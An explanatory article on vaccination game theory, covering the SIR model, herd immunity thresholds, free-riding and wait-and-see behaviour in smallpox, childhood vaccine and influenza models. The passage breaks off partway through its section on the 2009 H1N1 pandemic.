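# Free-riding and waiting in vaccination games, and why low uptake can worsen epidemics

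## How coverage sets the size of an epidemic, and what makes vaccination a game

A vaccination game is a mathematical model in which people decide whether, and when, to take a vaccine, and each person's risk of infection depends on what everyone else decides. It combines an epidemiological model of how an infection spreads through a population with a model of how people choose, which comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak*, which presents a vaccination game of its own, notes that researchers have built such games for diseases including smallpox, polio, Ebola and Covid-19. Researchers usually use them to study why voluntary vaccination falls short of the level that would prevent an outbreak, and how large the outbreak then becomes. Part of the answer follows from how the infection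 spreads, whatever people's reasons for staying unvaccinated.

### The SIR model and the herd immunity threshold

Most of these games rest on a model that two researchers in Edinburgh published almost a century ago: Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. In its simplest form everyone is in one of three states. Susceptible people (S) can catch the disease, infectious people (I) can pass it on, and recovered people (R) are immune for good. People mix at random, so new infections occur at a rate proportional to the number of susceptible people times the number of infectious ones. Infectious people recover at a constant rate. With S, I and R as shares of the population:

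dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the recovery rate, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Multiplying β by this duration gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, which is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The R in R0 is unrelated to the R for "recovered". If β is two-thirds of a person per day and an infection lasts three days on average, R0 = 2.

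That value is close to the estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic, and Wang, Bauch and colleagues (2016) use it in *Statistical physics of vaccination* to trace the course of an epidemic. One case leads to two, then four, then eight. The doubling slows as more contacts are with people who are already immune. Each case infects only 1.5 others once a quarter of the population is immune, and only one other once half is immune, which is when the epidemic peaks. It then declines, and by the end about 80% of the population has had the disease. Kermack and McKendrick had set out to learn whether an epidemic stops only when it runs out of susceptible people. They found that it stops earlier, when too few remain for each case to replace itself.

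Vaccination makes them scarce in advance. If a share p of the population takes a perfect vaccine before the outbreak, each early case infects R0(1 − p) people instead of R0. An epidemic cannot grow if that number is below 1, which means coverage above

1 − 1/R0.

This is the herd immunity threshold, which is 50% for R0 = 2. Wang and colleagues put it at 93.3% for measles in England and Wales before vaccination, when R0 was about 15.

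The threshold is higher for real vaccines because they are imperfect. Lin, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model*, model a vaccine that fully protects a fraction k of those who take it and does nothing for the rest. If a share p of the population is vaccinated, only kp is protected, so the threshold becomes (1 − 1/R0)/k. With R0 = 2 and k = 0.6, the threshold is 83% coverage. At the same R0, vaccinating everyone would not be enough if k were below 0.5.

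### How large the epidemic is below the threshold

Let w be the risk that an unvaccinated person catches the disease at some point in the outbreak. With a perfect vaccine only the unvaccinated can catch it, so the epidemic size, meaning the share of the whole population infected by the end, is (1 − p)w. The two quantities fix each other through the final-size relation:

w = 1 − exp(−R0(1 − p)w).

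*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives the reasoning behind this for the case without vaccination. Each case passes the germ to R0 people on average, picked at random. Over the whole outbreak, the average person therefore receives R0(1 − p)w transmissions, which is R0 times the epidemic size. (Transmissions to vaccinated people have no effect.) When transmissions occur randomly and independently, the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0(1 − p)w). Unvaccinated people who receive none stay healthy, and the rest are infected.

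The relation has no neat solution for w, but you can find w quickly on a calculator by guessing a value, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result until it stops changing. The table gives the answers for R0 = 2, along with the number of infections one more vaccination would prevent, split between the person vaccinated and everyone else. The split comes from a formula in Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues (2022), *Optimal Vaccine Subsidies for Epidemic Diseases*, applied to a perfect vaccine and an outbreak that starts from very few cases.

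| Coverage (p) | Risk if unvaccinated (w) | Epidemic size | Prevented in the person vaccinated | Prevented in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 49% | 4% | 2% | 0.04 | 1.93 |
| 40% | 31% | 19% | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| 30% | 51% | 36% | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Just below the threshold, each percentage point of coverage lost adds about two points of infection. The same holds for values of R0 other than 2. Kermack and McKendrick proved that when the susceptible population is slightly above the threshold level, the epidemic is about twice the excess. For a small epidemic of size z, replacing the exponential with the first terms of its series reduces the relation to z ≈ 2[(1 − p) − 1/R0], where the bracket is the susceptible share of the population minus its threshold level. The factor of two comes from overshoot. The epidemic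 peaks when infections have used up the excess, but many people are still infectious at that point and go on infecting others. In a small epidemic the decline mirrors the rise, so the susceptible population ends up as far below the threshold level as it started above it. The rule is accurate only near the threshold. With R0 = 2 and zero coverage, it predicts that 100% of people catch the disease, while the full relation gives 80%.

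At 49% coverage, one missed vaccination leads to nearly two infections on average. Almost all of this harm falls on others, because the unvaccinated person has only a 4% chance of catching the disease. The total is still nearly two because chains of transmission are very long near the threshold. A person who catches the disease has enough contact to infect two others on average, and about 49% of the population is neither vaccinated nor going to catch the disease anyway. Each extra case therefore creates about 0.98 further cases that would not otherwise have happened, and the chain adds up to roughly 50 infections. A 4% chance of starting such a chain gives an average of about two infections. At zero coverage, the person's own risk is 80%, but the chain is short because most of the people they might infect would have caught the disease from someone else.

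Boulier, Datta and Goldfarb (2007), in *Vaccination Externalities*, had already found, using parameters for influenza and mumps, that one vaccination can prevent more than one case among unvaccinated people, and that this benefit to others does not simply rise or fall as coverage increases. Lin and colleagues give an example with a less infectious virus, with R0 = 1.2 in a population of 500,000. If nobody were vaccinated, about 157,000 people would catch the disease. Vaccinating 50,000 people would lower that to 65,000. Of the 92,000 infections averted, only 15,700 would have been in vaccinated people.

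As a group, the unvaccinated get most of the benefit, but only because there are nine times as many of them. Vaccination prevented an average of 0.31 infections in each vaccinated person and 0.17 in each unvaccinated person. Lin and colleagues show that vaccinated people always gain at least as much protection as unvaccinated people, and that the two gain equally only once coverage reaches the threshold. Anyone who prefers to stay unvaccinated below the threshold must therefore be weighing something besides protection.

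These numbers depend on simplifications. The SIR model has no households, schools or age groups, and it assumes that people's behaviour stays fixed throughout the outbreak. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* points out that if people cut their contacts when cases are high, who infects whom depends on timing, and the simple derivation no longer works. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues call social distancing perhaps the key omission from their model, since it would flatten the curve. The table is therefore more useful as a guide to the shape of the relationship than as a forecast for any particular influenza season.

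### Payoffs, equilibrium and the social optimum

So far we have treated coverage as a number set from outside, but in a vaccination game it is the sum of individual decisions. *Game Theoretic Modelling of Infectious Disease Dynamics and Intervention Methods* (Chang, Piraveenan and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, sets out the standard vocabulary. The players are the people deciding, their strategies are the actions open to them, and a payoff is what a player ends up with, given their own action and everybody else's.

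In the simplest vaccination game, a person can either get vaccinated and bear the cost of that for certain, or decline and bear the cost of an infection with probability w. The relative cost c is the cost of vaccination divided by the cost of infection, so a person with c = 0.1 regards getting vaccinated as a tenth as bad as catching the disease. These are costs as people perceive them, so an exaggerated fear of side effects raises c just as a real side effect would. A person who cares only about their own payoff takes the vaccine if w is greater than c. Because w depends on coverage, people have to predict what others will do to work out their own best choice.

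A Nash equilibrium is a pattern of choices from which no one gains by changing only their own choice. In a supermarket, for example, shoppers join the shorter line until the lines are about equal, and after that nobody gets out faster by switching. In the vaccination game, coverage settles where an unvaccinated person's risk equals the relative cost. If the vaccine is perfect and has any cost, coverage cannot settle at 100%, because a single person who declined would run no risk. *Optimal H1N1 vaccination strategies based on self-interest versus group interest* makes this argument for pandemic influenza. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues found an exception when enough people are already infectious as the vaccine arrives. Even the last unvaccinated person then faces some danger, and everyone may choose to take a cheap vaccine against a very infectious disease.

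An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Ten friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. Each would choose the pasta if paying for it alone, but the steak costs each of them only a tenth of the difference in price, so all ten order steak and all ten pay for steak. No one can fix this by switching to pasta alone. The social optimum is the pattern of choices with the lowest total cost for the group, here ten plates of pasta. In a vaccination game it is the coverage at which the combined cost of infections and vaccinations,

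(1 − p)w + cp,

is smallest. For R0 = 2 the answer is surprisingly clear-cut. Each added vaccination prevents more infections than the one before it, right up to the threshold, so a half-hearted programme is never the cheapest. Either nobody should be vaccinated or exactly half the population should, and half is better as long as a vaccination costs less than about 1.6 infections. For any vaccine that people would consider taking for their own sake, then, the best coverage for the population is the full 50%.

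### Free-riding, waiting and what a free vaccine costs

Free-riding means staying unvaccinated because other people's vaccination already lowers one's own risk. It is possible because nobody can withhold herd immunity from the unvaccinated.

Ntais and Talias (2026), in *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, write that free-riding appears when vaccination costs a person more than it benefits them, but less than it benefits them and everyone else combined. In the 40% row of the table, one more vaccination would prevent 0.31 infections for the person who gets it and 1.78 in the whole population. At a relative cost of 0.4, that person declines because the cost is greater than their own benefit, even though it is less than the benefit to the population.

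The condition is slightly broader than the ordinary meaning of free-riding, which covers only people who would have accepted the vaccine if others had not. Someone with a relative cost of 0.9 would refuse the vaccine even if nobody else had taken it, because the risk at zero coverage is only 80%. Their refusal still harms others more than it benefits them, but it doesn't depend on others being vaccinated. Ntais and Talias also distinguish free-riders from people who stay unvaccinated because they cannot reach a clinic or distrust the people running it. A model of strategic choice explains these cases poorly, so low coverage alone does not show that anyone is free-riding.

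Making a vaccine free removes its price, which may be the smaller part of the total cost. Vaccination also has an opportunity cost, meaning whatever a person gives up to get it. A free influenza shot can still require a bus ride and unpaid time away from work, and leave someone with a sore arm for the evening. *Optimal governance and implementation of vaccination programmes to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* includes both the financial and the non-financial cost of vaccination in the payoff.

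Even small costs of this sort can keep coverage too low to prevent an epidemic. Suppose a person would lose five days to influenza and half a day to getting the free vaccine, so that c = 0.1. With R0 = 2 and coverage at 48%, an unvaccinated person's risk of infection is about 8%, an expected loss of 0.4 days. Vaccination would take more time than it saves that person on average, though coverage is still two percentage points short of preventing the epidemic. The same happens for any cost above zero, because the personal benefit of a perfect vaccine shrinks to zero as coverage approaches the threshold.

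People who decline a vaccine today may still accept it later. Those who wait and see put off the decision to learn more about the vaccine or the epidemic, or in the hope that other people's vaccination will make their own unnecessary. People do the same with new phones, letting others discover the faults. Chang and colleagues note that, within a season, an unvaccinated person can still change their mind but a vaccinated person cannot. Keeping that choice open can be valuable, which helps explain why waiting appeals to people.

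Waiting also delays protection. At the start of an outbreak with R0 = 2 and three days between one generation of cases and the next, the number of new cases per generation grows eightfold in nine days. Someone who spends those nine days reading about side effects learns something, but may catch the disease before deciding. The final-size relation leaves out the effects of waiting because it assumes that everyone who will ever take the vaccine has done so before the first case, so a game about waiting has to follow the epidemic through time.

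Games also differ in how people decide whether to vaccinate. In some, everyone knows w and compares it with c. In others, people judge by their own past experience or follow imitation dynamics, copying the choices of others who fared better. The decision rule determines whether coverage settles and, if so, at what level.

### Four meanings of "worse"

The claim that low uptake makes epidemics worse can mean at least four things, which rest on different assumptions.

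The simplest sense in which low uptake worsens an epidemic is that more people are infected than at higher coverage. With R0 = 2, an epidemic infects 19% of the population at 40% coverage, and no epidemic occurs at 50%. This follows from transmission alone, whether people stayed unvaccinated out of calculation, fear or lack of a clinic, so no game is needed to explain it.

Showing that voluntary vaccination leaves a population worse off than it could be requires deciding how bad vaccination is compared with infection, then showing that individual choices miss the social optimum. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues prove that in their model voluntary coverage never exceeds the optimum and often falls short, because buyers ignore the infections they would prevent in others. The proof assumes that people consider only their own payoff, and a population that cared enough about strangers could reach the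 optimum.

A model of a single outbreak can't show why a later season would be worse, because that requires a link between one outbreak and the next. The link may be biological. Kermack and McKendrick warned that the longer an epidemic is delayed, the greater the eventual catastrophe, provided the population keeps growing in the meantime. The link may also be people's memory of past outbreaks. Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano (2025), in *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling*, describe models in which reluctance to vaccinate rises when a disease is rare and seems harmless, and falls during severe outbreaks. In such models, a year with few cases can reduce vaccination and so lead to a worse outbreak later.

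The final-size relation rules out the strongest claim, that low uptake can make an epidemic worse than no vaccination at all. The epidemic in the table is largest at zero coverage, and every perfect vaccination given before the outbreak makes it smaller or leaves it at zero. A vaccination programme can lead to more infections than no programme only if something raises transmission by more than the vaccine lowers it. For example, people might mix much more freely because they trust a vaccine that only partly protects them. A model that reaches this result has added an assumption of this kind, and the result is only as believable as that assumption.

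## Smallpox and childhood vaccines: deciding once and free-riding

In 2003 the United States was deciding who should get the smallpox vaccine. The disease had been gone since the 1970s, but officials feared that someone might release the virus deliberately. The government made vaccination compulsory for the armed forces and voluntary for up to ten million emergency workers, but had not decided whether everyone else could choose to have it. In *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) worked out what would happen if everyone had that choice and cared only about their own survival.

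### Smallpox: vaccination before an attack that may never come

People in this game have two options. A vaccinator takes the vaccine now. A delayer declines it and seeks it only if an attack happens. The payoffs count nothing but deaths. The vaccine kills about one person in a million, so that is a vaccinator's risk. Smallpox kills 30% of those who catch it, and a delayer's risk of death is

r[φ(p) × 0.3 + (1 − φ(p)) × 0.000001].

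Here r is the probability of an attack, and φ(p) is the probability that, if an attack happens, a delayer catches smallpox before the emergency vaccination campaign reaches them. φ(p) falls as p, the vaccination coverage before the attack, rises. The value of r is assumed to be 1%, not estimated from data.

To find φ(p), they simulated an attack in which 5,000 people breathe in the virus, for example in an airport. Those already vaccinated are immune, and the rest start an epidemic with R0 = 5. Two weeks later, the authorities begin vaccinating a tenth of the population per day and continue until nobody is left to vaccinate.

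With these numbers, self-interest leads 19% of people to get vaccinated in advance. The coverage that minimises total deaths is 47%. Expected deaths are 54% higher at 19% coverage than at 47%.

The absolute numbers behind that percentage are small. At 19% coverage, both options carry a one-in-a-million risk of death. For a delayer, this is the 1% chance of an attack, times the roughly 1 in 3,000 chance of catching smallpox in it, times the 30% chance of dying from the disease. In a population of 290 million, that makes 290 expected deaths, against about 190 at the optimal coverage of 47%. These averages include the 99% chance that no attack occurs. If one does occur, the same figures imply about 23,000 deaths at 19% coverage and about 5,000 at 47%. The higher coverage causes some 80 additional deaths from the vaccine, whether or not there is an attack.

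Bauch and colleagues also ran the model 100,000 times with parameter values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Self-interested coverage never exceeded the optimum. On average, it was 48%, compared with an optimum of 65%, and led to 22% more deaths. The average coverage gap was smaller than in the main case.

Americans seemed more willing to be vaccinated than the people in the model. In polls, about 60% said they would take the vaccine before an attack, but the model produces that figure only if people put the chance of an attack at 4.7%. Perhaps they did, or perhaps they were not weighing risks in this way at all. The model's result describes what self-interest would produce, so it is not evidence that Americans were about to free-ride.

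People in this game may delay vaccination because other people's immunity slows the epidemic and because the emergency campaign offers a second chance at the vaccine. In *Game theory of pre-emptive vaccination before bioterrorism or accidental release of smallpox*, Molina and Earn (2015) found that initial improvements to the emergency response save no lives, because fewer people get vaccinated in advance, which exactly cancels the benefit.

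At an equilibrium where some people vaccinate and others delay, the two options are equally risky. The vaccinator's risk is one in a million however good the emergency response is, so the delayer's risk is also one in a million. Deaths begin to fall only once the response is so good that nobody vaccinates beforehand. Molina and Earn found that a campaign starting at once, at the speed assumed in 2003, would be past that point. A later start makes that point harder to reach, and after a long enough delay no feasible effort can reach it. In that case the practical way to reduce deaths is to make the vaccine safer.

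### Childhood diseases: a lifetime of risk

Measles and whooping cough (pertussis) can spread without a deliberate attack. Where they circulate constantly, an unvaccinated child is at risk every year until they catch the disease or die of something else. *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) modeled vaccination decisions under this risk as a game between parents, and much of the later work builds on that model.

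Parents decide once, at birth. They all have the same information and weigh it in the same way. Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2023), in *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games*, write out the transmission model in full. It is the SIR model with births and deaths added, so new susceptible children keep arriving and the disease settles at a steady level instead of dying out.

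At the steady level each case infects exactly one other person, so the susceptible share of the population must be 1/R0. This is enough to work out the lifetime risk. Suppose R0 = 10 and coverage is 80%. Of every 100 children born, 20 start life susceptible. Deaths from other causes strike everyone at the same rate, and a tenth of the population is susceptible, so 10 of every 100 people who die have never caught the disease or had the vaccine. Of the 20 who started out susceptible, then, 10 escape and 10 are infected, and the risk is 50%. In general an unvaccinated person's lifetime risk is

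w = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)).

As before, coverage settles where this risk equals c. Solving for p gives

p* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − c)),

provided c is below 1 − 1/R0, which is the risk when nobody is vaccinated. If c is higher than that, no parent accepts the vaccine and p* is zero. For R0 = 10, where the herd immunity threshold is 90%, the formula gives:

| Relative cost (c) | Equilibrium coverage | Share of all children who ever catch the disease |
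|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 88.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.9 or more | 0% | 90% |

As in a single outbreak, any downside to vaccination, however small, keeps coverage below the threshold. Bauch and Earn concluded that self-interest might prevent a vaccine from ever eradicating a disease.

Free-riding causes only a small loss here. At c = 0.1, every family bears an expected cost of 0.1 infections, either as the certain cost of the vaccine or as a 10% risk of the disease. If coverage were held at the threshold, the average would be 0.09. The difference is small because stopping such an infectious disease requires vaccinating nearly everyone, so even at the threshold few families avoid the cost of the vaccine. This comparison leaves out the benefit to later generations, who could stop vaccinating after eradication, as they did with smallpox.

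The claim about eradication depends a good deal on two of the assumptions. The first is that all parents see the same costs. *Evolving public perceptions and stability in vaccine uptake*, a later reply, assumes instead that people hold different beliefs about the costs of vaccination and infection. The best individual choices can then produce any level of uptake, from no vaccination to universal vaccination.

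The other assumption is that each family decides alone. Balabanova and Duong (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination*, let a share ε of the population change behaviour together, so its members benefit from each other's vaccination. Putting the lifetime risk above into their equation gives coverage of 1 − (1 − ε)/(R0(1 − c)), up to the threshold. With R0 = 10 and c = 0.1, a bloc of 5% raises coverage from 88.9% to 89.4%, and a bloc of 10% raises it to the threshold. A tenth of a country is a very large group to act together, but a village or congregation whose members mix mostly with each other may come closer to acting as such a bloc.

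### Why a vaccine scare does lasting damage

Bauch and Earn used their game to study vaccine scares, in which parents come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a vaccine is more dangerous than they had thought. They concluded that a rise in perceived risk tends to reduce coverage more when the disease is more infectious. They also concluded that coverage is hard to restore to its old level after a scare, even if the perceived risk has fallen a long way.

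The table shows where the first conclusion comes from. With R0 = 10, coverage hardly changes while c is small, but it drops from 50% to zero as c rises from 0.8 to 0.9. With R0 = 5, coverage drops by only 33 points over the last 0.1 rise in c before it reaches zero. Coverage against a very infectious disease therefore stays high until the vaccine looks almost as bad as the disease, and then falls sharply. This applies only to bad scares. If c rises from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage falls by 9 points when R0 = 10 and by 18 points when R0 = 5, so a mild scare reduces coverage more for the less infectious disease.

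Uptake is hard to restore because of how strong parents' incentives are to refuse the vaccine and to accept it. If R0 = 10 and c = 0.1, as before, and a newspaper story convinces parents that the vaccine is twice as bad as the disease, each parent at first gains the equivalent of avoiding 1.9 infections by refusing. Even when nobody vaccinates and the risk of disease has risen to 90%, a parent still gains 1.1 by refusing, so nothing in the game slows the fall in uptake.

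Now suppose the story turns out to be false and c returns to 0.1. With coverage at zero, a parent gains 0.8 by accepting the vaccine. At 80% coverage the gain is 0.4, and at 88% it is less than 0.07. The incentive to accept the vaccine weakens as more parents accept it, whereas the incentive to refuse it stayed large as coverage fell. They differ because there is no limit to how dangerous people can imagine a vaccine to be, but the risk of infection cannot exceed 100%. If a milder scare had raised c only to 0.5, the incentive to accept the vaccine again would start out exactly as strong as the incentive to refuse it had been.

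These figures also make the recovery look better than it would be, because they assume that the disease is always at its steady level for the current coverage. In practice, it takes time for unvaccinated children to build up and for the disease to return, and until it does, parents see little reason to hurry.

Coverage may not recover at all if the vaccine is imperfect. Augsburger and colleagues studied a leaky vaccine, which lowers the chance of infection at every exposure but never to zero. Such a vaccine can produce several equilibria for some parameter values. With R0 = 5, a vaccine that blocks 85% of infections at each exposure, and c = 0.435, their formulas give one stable equilibrium at 62% coverage and another at zero, with a tipping point at 21%.

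This happens because the disease is so common at zero coverage that it eventually infects many vaccinated people too. The vaccine then lowers a person's lifetime risk from 80% to about 38%, slightly less than c, the reduction that would make vaccination worthwhile. At 46% coverage it lowers the risk from 72% to 28%, slightly more than c. Each vaccination makes the vaccine more worthwhile for the next person, which is the opposite of free-riding. If a scare pushed coverage below 21%, coverage would fall to zero and stay there, even after every parent had returned to their earlier opinion of the vaccine. With this vaccine and this R0, this happens only in a narrow range, with c between about 0.425 and 0.442.

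Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, compared the theory with coverage and case data from two vaccine scares in England and Wales, over the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s and the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine in the 1990s. Uptake took four to five years to reach its lowest point in both, which is hard to reconcile with a game in which everyone adjusts at once. Their model therefore lets parents learn from one another. Wang and colleagues report that the best-fitting version combined this learning with a response to the level of disease, and that it gave good predictions for whooping cough up to ten years ahead.

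That is decent support for the idea that disease brings parents back to vaccinating. It is weaker support for the idea that the game explains why they stop, because Bauch and Bhattacharyya supplied the scare, as a rise and fall in perceived vaccine risk, from outside the model.

### The same choice for one influenza season

An influenza season is over in months, so the risk that matters is the risk of catching the disease in a single outbreak. The final-size relation gives this risk as w = 1 − exp(−R0(1 − p)w). At equilibrium w equals c, so we can put c in its place:

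1 − c = exp(−R0(1 − p)c).

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for p gives

p* = 1 + ln(1 − c)/(R0c).

This holds if c is below the risk at zero coverage, which is about 80% when R0 = 2. If c is higher, nobody takes the vaccine.

Let R0 = 2 and c = 0.2, so a person who would lose five days to influenza would lose one to the vaccine. Then ln(1 − c) = ln(0.8) = −0.223, and dividing by R0 × c = 0.4 gives −0.558. Coverage therefore settles at 1 − 0.558, or 44%. Each of the other 56% has a 20% chance of infection, so 11% of the population catches influenza.

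At 44% coverage, everyone's expected loss is one day, or 0.2 of an infection. Vaccinated people lose that day for certain, while unvaccinated people have a one-in-five chance of losing five days. If half the population were vaccinated, there would be no epidemic, and the average loss would be 0.1 of an infection. Reaching that level would take 6 more vaccinations per 100 people and would prevent 11 infections. But no one has a reason to be among the six, because getting vaccinated would not reduce their own expected loss. Once one of them did, the risk of infection would fall slightly, and the other five would have less to gain from the vaccine.

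Suppose the clinic is far away and opens only during working hours, raising the vaccine's opportunity cost so that c = 0.5. Then p* = 1 + ln(0.5)/(2 × 0.5), which is 31%, and 35% of the population catches influenza. Coverage has fallen by 13 or 14 points and infections have tripled. The best coverage for the population is still 50%, at an average cost of 0.25, while everyone's expected cost under voluntary vaccination is 0.5.

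The expected cost at equilibrium is always c, for the same reason that deaths in the smallpox game stay at one per million. If a new clinic nearby lowers c from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected cost falls by 0.3 for everybody, including people who never use the clinic. The unvaccinated benefit from a lower risk of infection.

Free-riding is much more wasteful here than it is for measles. In both games, the lowest possible average cost is c(1 − 1/R0), achieved by vaccinating up to the threshold and no further. Voluntary vaccination leads to an average cost of c, so the population could save half its costs when R0 = 2 but only a tenth when R0 = 10.

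The influenza formula describes each season in isolation, but people decide again every year with the last season in mind, which changes the vaccination game.

### Is vaccination a prisoner's dilemma?

Writers often call vaccination a prisoner's dilemma. In Wang and colleagues' version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $3 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get $1 each instead of $3.

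Bauch, Galvani and Earn compared the vaccination game to the prisoner's dilemma, and the two are similar at high coverage. With 49% coverage and R0 = 2, an unvaccinated person has a 4% chance of infection, so anyone with c = 0.2 is better off refusing the vaccine. Wang and colleagues point out that the comparison fails at low coverage. If nobody else is vaccinated, the risk is 80%, and the same person should get the vaccine. A prisoner does best to defect whatever the other prisoner does, but here the best choice switches from vaccinating to refusing once coverage passes 44%.

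One could try to rescue the label by making the vaccine so costly that refusing is always best. For R0 = 2 this requires c above 0.8. But then a world in which everyone is vaccinated costs each person more than 0.8, and a world in which nobody is vaccinated costs each person 0.8. Universal cooperation would be worse than universal defection, which is not a prisoner's dilemma either. With a perfect vaccine and identical people the two conditions can never hold together, whatever the value of R0. (A conflict remains even so, because vaccinating half the population is still the best policy up to c = 1.6.)

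Ntais and Talias write that vaccination can resemble several games, depending on the disease, the vaccine and social norms. One is the snowdrift game, which fits the perfect-vaccine case better. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would like the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than spend the night in the car. Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does, so some shovelling usually gets done. Ntais and Talias also mention coordination games, in which people do best by doing what others do. The leaky vaccine, with its tipping point, is an example.

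Sharma, Menon and colleagues (2017), in *Epidemic prevalence information on social networks mediates emergent collective outcomes*, let the game change as the epidemic spreads. Each person considers how common the disease is and how many of their neighbours are immune. Whatever others do, vaccinating is best when disease is common and few neighbours are immune, and refusing is best when disease is rare and most neighbours are immune. When disease is common and many neighbours are immune, the payoffs have the form of the snowdrift game.

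Sharma and colleagues do find a prisoner's dilemma when there is little disease and few people are immune. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who find it at high coverage. The results differ because people in the 2017 model respond to current disease levels, while those in the simpler games foresee the whole outbreak. At the start of an epidemic, with few cases and nobody immune, a short-sighted person sees little reason to get vaccinated, while a far-sighted one sees an 80% risk. Sharma and colleagues chose the payoffs so that these four games would appear, so their model illustrates the possibility without establishing it.

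Taken literally, the prisoner's dilemma label implies that no one would get vaccinated in a voluntary programme, whereas in the games above coverage rises by itself to somewhat below the threshold and stays there. The label also implies that every unvaccinated person lowers the total payoff, but with R0 = 2 the best outcome for the population leaves half of it unvaccinated. The problem at equilibrium is the missing 6%, and there is no way to tell which of the unvaccinated they are.

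### How soon free-riding begins after a new vaccine arrives

The discussion of childhood vaccines so far applies to long-running programmes. When a vaccine is new, the disease is still widespread and there is no herd immunity from vaccination to exploit. Even so, Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball (2010), in *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs*, found that free-riding takes only two to five years to appear in their model.

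The players are children born in successive years, whose parents decide whether to vaccinate them at 12 months. The vaccine is free, and the disease behaves like measles. Infection is worse for younger children, with a penalty of 0.1 in the first year of life, 0.01 from age one to four, and 0.001 after that. The model was also run with a milder disease whose penalties are a tenth as large. In the runs plotted year by year, the vaccine has a penalty of 0.0001, which is 1% of the penalty for catching the severe disease at age one to four and 10% of the penalty for catching the mild one at that age.

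The eight scenarios differ in the severity of the disease, the efficacy of the vaccine (95% or 70%) and whether cases arrive from abroad. In all eight, every child in the first year's group gets the vaccine. Each vaccinated group slightly lowers the risk for the next, until one group's parents decide that their children don't need the vaccine.

It happens so soon because children mix mostly with others of about their own age. A few years of high vaccination are enough to protect the next toddlers, long before much of the population has been vaccinated. But when a group skips the vaccine, the children born after them have less protection, and the next outbreak is likely to infect these younger children at an age when the disease is more dangerous. Their parents therefore tend to go back to vaccinating.

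When the disease is severe, coverage stays close to 100% for the first four or five years, then drops but remains fairly high, with small adjustments after outbreaks. When the disease is mild, coverage swings widely from one year's children to the next, and in some years no parent accepts the vaccine. This may be because the penalty for catching the mild disease after the age of five is exactly the same as the penalty for vaccination, so a child who avoids infection until then loses nothing by going unvaccinated.

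A more effective vaccine can make parents less willing to accept its risks. If a disease is severe and the vaccine works in only 70% of children, the disease keeps circulating even at full coverage, so parents keep vaccinating. A vaccine that works in 95% of children can nearly eliminate the disease, which removes the main reason to vaccinate. For a mild disease, the less effective vaccine lowers coverage overall because it offers less protection against something parents did not fear much.

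The later swings are the least believable part, because they require parents to foresee the outbreaks of the coming years and how the parents of children not yet born will respond. Even according to the paper, models with perfectly rational people tend to oscillate more than real populations do. The early drop requires less foresight, because parents need only notice that measles has become rare.

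In the model, the first few groups of parents would accept a vaccine with a penalty of 0.001 or more, ten times the value in the plotted runs, but this tolerance falls sharply within about five years. If the early drop is real, news of a side effect that would not have deterred parents in the programme's first year could lead most parents to refuse the vaccine in its sixth.

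## The 2009 influenza pandemic: waiting while others go first

In most of the games above, people decide once, at a fixed time. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, people could also choose when to get vaccinated, and many delayed. They worried most about side effects, because nobody had run large safety studies of this vaccine, although very similar ones had proved safe. Bhattacharyya and Bauch (2011), in *“Wait and see” vaccinating behavior during a pandemic*, used a game to model what happens when everyone can wait.

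People who vaccinate early help those who wait in two ways. They slow the epidemic, as in any vaccination game, and they provide evidence about the vaccine's safety. Once thousands of people have had the vaccine without trouble, everyone else has less reason to fear it.

### A game with 54 strategies

Each person picks one of 54 strategies: vaccinate before the outbreak, vaccinate in one of its 52 weeks, or never vaccinate. A weekly clinic offers the vaccine free to everyone. The vaccine takes two weeks to work, after which it fully protects 75% of those who take it and does nothing for the rest.

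The epidemic follows the SIR model in a population of 100,000. The transmission rate is 0.6 per day and the recovery rate 0.33 per day, so R0 is about 1.8. Once a week, people whose vaccination succeeded move from the susceptible group to the immune group.

Everyone starts with a payoff of 1, which stands for full health. Vaccination subtracts r_vac and infection subtracts r_inf. For someone who takes the vaccine in week k, the payoff is

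1 − r_vac − r_inf × E − (1 − ε) × r_inf × F.

Here ε is the efficacy of the vaccine, E is the chance of catching influenza by the end of week k + 1, before the vaccine takes effect, and F is the chance that an unprotected person catches it after that. For someone vaccinated in advance, E is zero. Someone who never gets vaccinated should lose only r_inf times the chance of infection over the whole outbreak. The manuscript's formula also includes r_vac for these people, apparently by mistake. If this were intended, people could not avoid r_vac by refusing the vaccine, so nobody would refuse it.

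The baseline values are r_vac = 0.0005 and r_inf = 0.001, so the relative cost c is 0.5. Other runs use a much worse disease, with r_inf at 0.02 or 0.03.

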